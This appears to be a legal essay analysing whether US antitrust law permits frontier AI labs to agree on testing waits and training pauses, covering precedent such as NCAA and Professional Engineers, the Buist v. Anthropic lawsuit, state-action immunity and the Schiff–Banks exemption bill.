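The NCAA, which organises American college sport, had limited the number of football games that colleges could show on television. The Court accepted that colleges need some common rules, because a team cannot play a league season alone. But it struck down the limits because they raised prices and reduced the number of televised games without a good justification. The Court did not require a detailed market study first, because the restriction on output was obvious.

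The labs are in a weaker position than the colleges were, because a lab can build and sell a model without any agreement with its rivals. But the labs do need an agreement to test each other's unreleased models, so their best argument is the ancillary restraints doctrine. The 30-day wait is closely connected to the tests, and a court would probably apply the rule of reason to it if the tests took about 30 days and the labs could launch as soon as testing ended.

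The training pause is harder to defend as ancillary, because A, B and C can test each other's models while all three continue training. Describing the project more broadly, as containing dangerous abilities as well as finding them, would not help, because the pause would then be the project itself, and an ancillary restraint has to be subordinate to something else. *Princo*, the case about recordable discs, does not solve the problem, because it concerned promises not to compete with the partners' own technology.

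The labs could also argue that the per se rule is only for restraints that courts know well, and that no court has judged an AI pause. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), a case about doctors who had agreed on maximum fees. It refused to justify the per se rule again for each industry that was new to antitrust litigation. Courts already have plenty of experience with agreements to produce less, even if they have little with AI.

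A general promise to improve models more slowly would therefore carry the greatest risk of per se treatment. Labs would have a stronger argument for the rule of reason if a pause started only after a failed test and ended when they had fixed the fault, though I think that argument could still fail.

### Whether safety can justify a pause

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society's ethics code barred members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court replied that the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is good, so a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The Court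 also said that an exception for dangerous products would practically repeal the statute, because badly made cars, drugs, aircraft parts and countless other products can hurt people.

One possible reply for the labs, according to Felstead, is that AI could cause catastrophes whose victims mostly have no dealings with them, so a court might be more lenient. This differs less from engineering than it sounds, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The labs would have to rely on the scale of the danger, and *Professional Engineers* gives judges no obvious way to take scale into account.

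A better reply is that the engineers' ban covered every project, simple or complicated, while a triggered pause covers only models like the one that failed. This is a good argument for a narrow clause but not for a general slowdown.

The labs could also argue that safety benefits competition. Customers want safe models but cannot easily judge their safety, so a testing period could improve the product and give buyers better information. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a federal appeals court was receptive to a similar argument from universities that had agreed on how to calculate financial aid, and told the trial court to consider whether the agreement improved education and gave poorer students more choice. But in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that college sport's social aims justified relaxing antitrust law for it, and said that such requests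 should go to Congress.

An expert who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November 2026 opposed weighing safety against competition at all. The expert wrote that agencies lack the expertise to do this, and that accepting one outside goal would make it hard to refuse others. This objection is fair against a general safety defence but less convincing against a short wait for tests, because a court can assess such a wait as a matter of product quality.

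Felstead points out that an effective pause needs commitments, notices, verification and consequences for cheating, all of which help a plaintiff prove in court that the labs had an agreement.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies violated section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their models more slowly. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial, and they seek to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

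#### Proving an agreement

The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' responses as acceptance. According to Levine, the complaint quotes Elon Musk as writing "Dario is right" about an hour after the proposal appeared. Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and linked it to a standards body he had proposed in July.

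These statements show that the executives agreed with an idea, but not necessarily that they made promises to each other. Musk's three words, for instance, do not commit SpaceXAI to anything. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough on its own.

The plaintiffs' more useful evidence is an alleged working group of company representatives that had met regularly since July. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The defendants can reply that companies may work together on tests without agreeing to slow down. SpaceXAI can also point out that Lehane did not mention it.

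In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) describes the plaintiffs' argument that Amodei asked for a waiver because the companies knew their conduct was legally risky, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows intent. The first inference is weak, since a careful company might ask for legal certainty about lawful talks. Altman's statement is more awkward for OpenAI, but he may only have meant that the companies could do a lot of safety work under existing law.

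The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They may not need to, because under *Professional Engineers* even a sincere concern may be no defence. They also accept that the companies can ask Congress for regulation or an exemption, which the Noerr-Pennington doctrine would protect anyway.

#### Proving a loss

The subscribers argue that they pay for steady improvements, so if the companies improve their models more slowly, each subscriber gets less for the same monthly price. Under this theory, small individual losses could add up to large damages. If slower progress reduced the value of a $20 subscription by 5 per cent, each subscriber would lose $1 a month. Ten million subscribers would lose $120 million in a year, or $360 million after trebling.

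But the plaintiffs would have to show how good the models would have been without the agreement. They also admit that the alleged agreement is too recent to have affected the products on sale. That is less of a problem for their injunction claim, because section 16 of the Clayton Act requires only a threatened loss.

#### Status and the role of the Act

By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had responded, and the court had not certified a class. Levine gives response deadlines of 14 October for OpenAI and 15 October for the others, and a first case conference on 23 December.

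Neither Levine nor Stan mentions a notified venture. Filing a notification now would not limit the companies' damages in this suit, because the plaintiffs sued first. An earlier notification would not have helped much either, because a promise to slow the pace of improvement would be excluded conduct.

### Ways to pause within the law

#### Decisions that each lab makes alone

A lab can safely decide on its own, and announce, that it will not release any model that fails a stated test, but it may lose customers to a less careful rival. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. The letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but Felstead notes that no lab paused.

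A promise to pause if others do is riskier, because another company can accept it. If B publicly does so, a plaintiff can argue that the two have an agreement, as the *Buist* plaintiffs do. OpenAI's charter contains an older promise of this kind, to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead argues that OpenAI could stop competing unilaterally, but that the other project would presumably have to consent to its help, which could turn the arrangement into an agreement to restrict output.

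Separate contracts with an auditor can carry nearly as little antitrust risk as decisions made alone if each lab negotiates its own terms and pauses only when its own model fails. A lab's contract should not depend on what its rivals sign. This design leaves out the third step of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which the other labs pause when one lab's model fails.

#### A legal duty to pause

If a statute required developers to stop at a stated level of danger, they would not need to agree with one another to do so. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Fortune reported that President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation.

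*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that states already have the power to let AI companies coordinate on safety without violating federal antitrust law. The state-action doctrine supports this argument. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that restricted raisin sales, even though growers sent at least 90 per cent of their raisins out of state.

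A state must supervise the labs' arrangement as well as permit it. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that state supervisors must review the substance of private decisions and be able to veto or change them. A state official would therefore have to examine each pause, with staff who understand the tests. The FTC's objections to the Clean Truck Partnership suggest that federal enforcers would scrutinize such an arrangement, and other states could still try to sue under their own laws.

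#### An amendment to the Act

Felstead suggests that Congress could amend the Act to cover limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk. The process would have to be transparent, temporary and open to review, and only specific triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous ability, would count. Congress would need to add exceptions to paragraphs (2), (3) and (6).

The amendment would give the labs the rule of reason and single damages, but it might not make a pause lawful. A court that followed *Professional Engineers* could still refuse to weigh safety against the loss of competition, and the pause would then fail under the rule of reason. Congress would also have to tell courts to count safety as a benefit.

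#### The Schiff–Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would go further. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers agreements to delay or limit the release, training or testing of AI, as well as the information sharing that commentators tend to focus on. Such agreements would not violate antitrust law if their only purpose was to reduce certain security risks.

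The listed risks include help with biological or cyber weapons, serious disruption of infrastructure, theft by China and other named countries, and a substantial loss of human control over AI. The bill also covers AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to one of these risks. It uses the 2015 cybersecurity statute's definition of antitrust law, which includes state laws consistent with the federal ones.

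| | The Act | The Schiff–Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on a covered agreement | Rule of reason, and single damages after notification | No antitrust violation |
| Agreements to delay releases or training | Excluded, except for the venture's own research and production | Covered if they meet the conditions |
| Notice to the government | Within 90 days of a written agreement | Before the delay begins |
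| Publicity | The government publishes a notice | The notice is exempt from public disclosure |
| Burden of proof | Unsettled, but probably on the defendants | On the defendants |

The training pause in the model agreement would fit the bill's terms well if A's model had failed a test of whether it gives help with pathogens. The labs would have to tell the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction went. It is unclear whether one filing at signing would be enough or they would have to file again after each failed test. A general slowdown would be harder to bring under the bill, because the labs would have to connect it to a specific risk.

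The labs would also have to prove good faith and an exclusive purpose, meaning that any other purposes played only an "insubstantial part". That could be hard to prove. If C was months behind its rivals, it would benefit from a pause whatever its motives, and a single email from a sales manager celebrating the delay could become the main evidence at trial.

Under one provision of the bill, the exemption does not permit price fixing, market allocation or boycotts, but that provision refers only to the part on sharing information. For agreements on delay, customers would have to rely on the exclusive-purpose test to keep those practices illegal. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, lists the same practices as illegal without drawing that distinction. Congress could fix this gap by extending the provision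 to agreements on delay.

The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an exempt pause that was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. The government might argue, for example, that a pause by American labs would let Chinese developers catch up.

*Just Security*'s article argues for the bill, and its authors advised the bill's sponsors. They argue that the Act's notification process does not suit researchers who need to contact each other quickly without a formal contract, and that official reviews can take months. They also cite testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. His testimony is good evidence that labs are cautious, but it does not show that the discussions would be illegal.

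Representatives from both parties introduced a House version on the same day. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) page *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists nine co-sponsors for the House bill and no action beyond introduction. In September, Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. Congress had enacted no exemption when the *Buist* plaintiffs sued the next day.

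### The case against an exemption

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a "ruse". ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, warns that a group of AI companies cooperating on defence could become a front for a cartel, and suggests business review letters to prevent that. The concern is reasonable even if every executive is sincere, because a pause protects whoever is ahead when it begins. A smaller lab that was about to overtake the leaders would lose its chance, and its customers would miss out on a better or cheaper product.

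Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November also opposed an exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought a standards body could handle safety concerns under existing law, and a third preferred direct regulation of AI because the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. The main supporter of special treatment wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, to avoid a "slippery slope".

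One expert preferred agency guidance to a statute because officials can revise it more easily. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably true of shared tests and incident notices. Guidance would help much less with a joint pause, because it would not stop customers like the *Buist* plaintiffs from suing.
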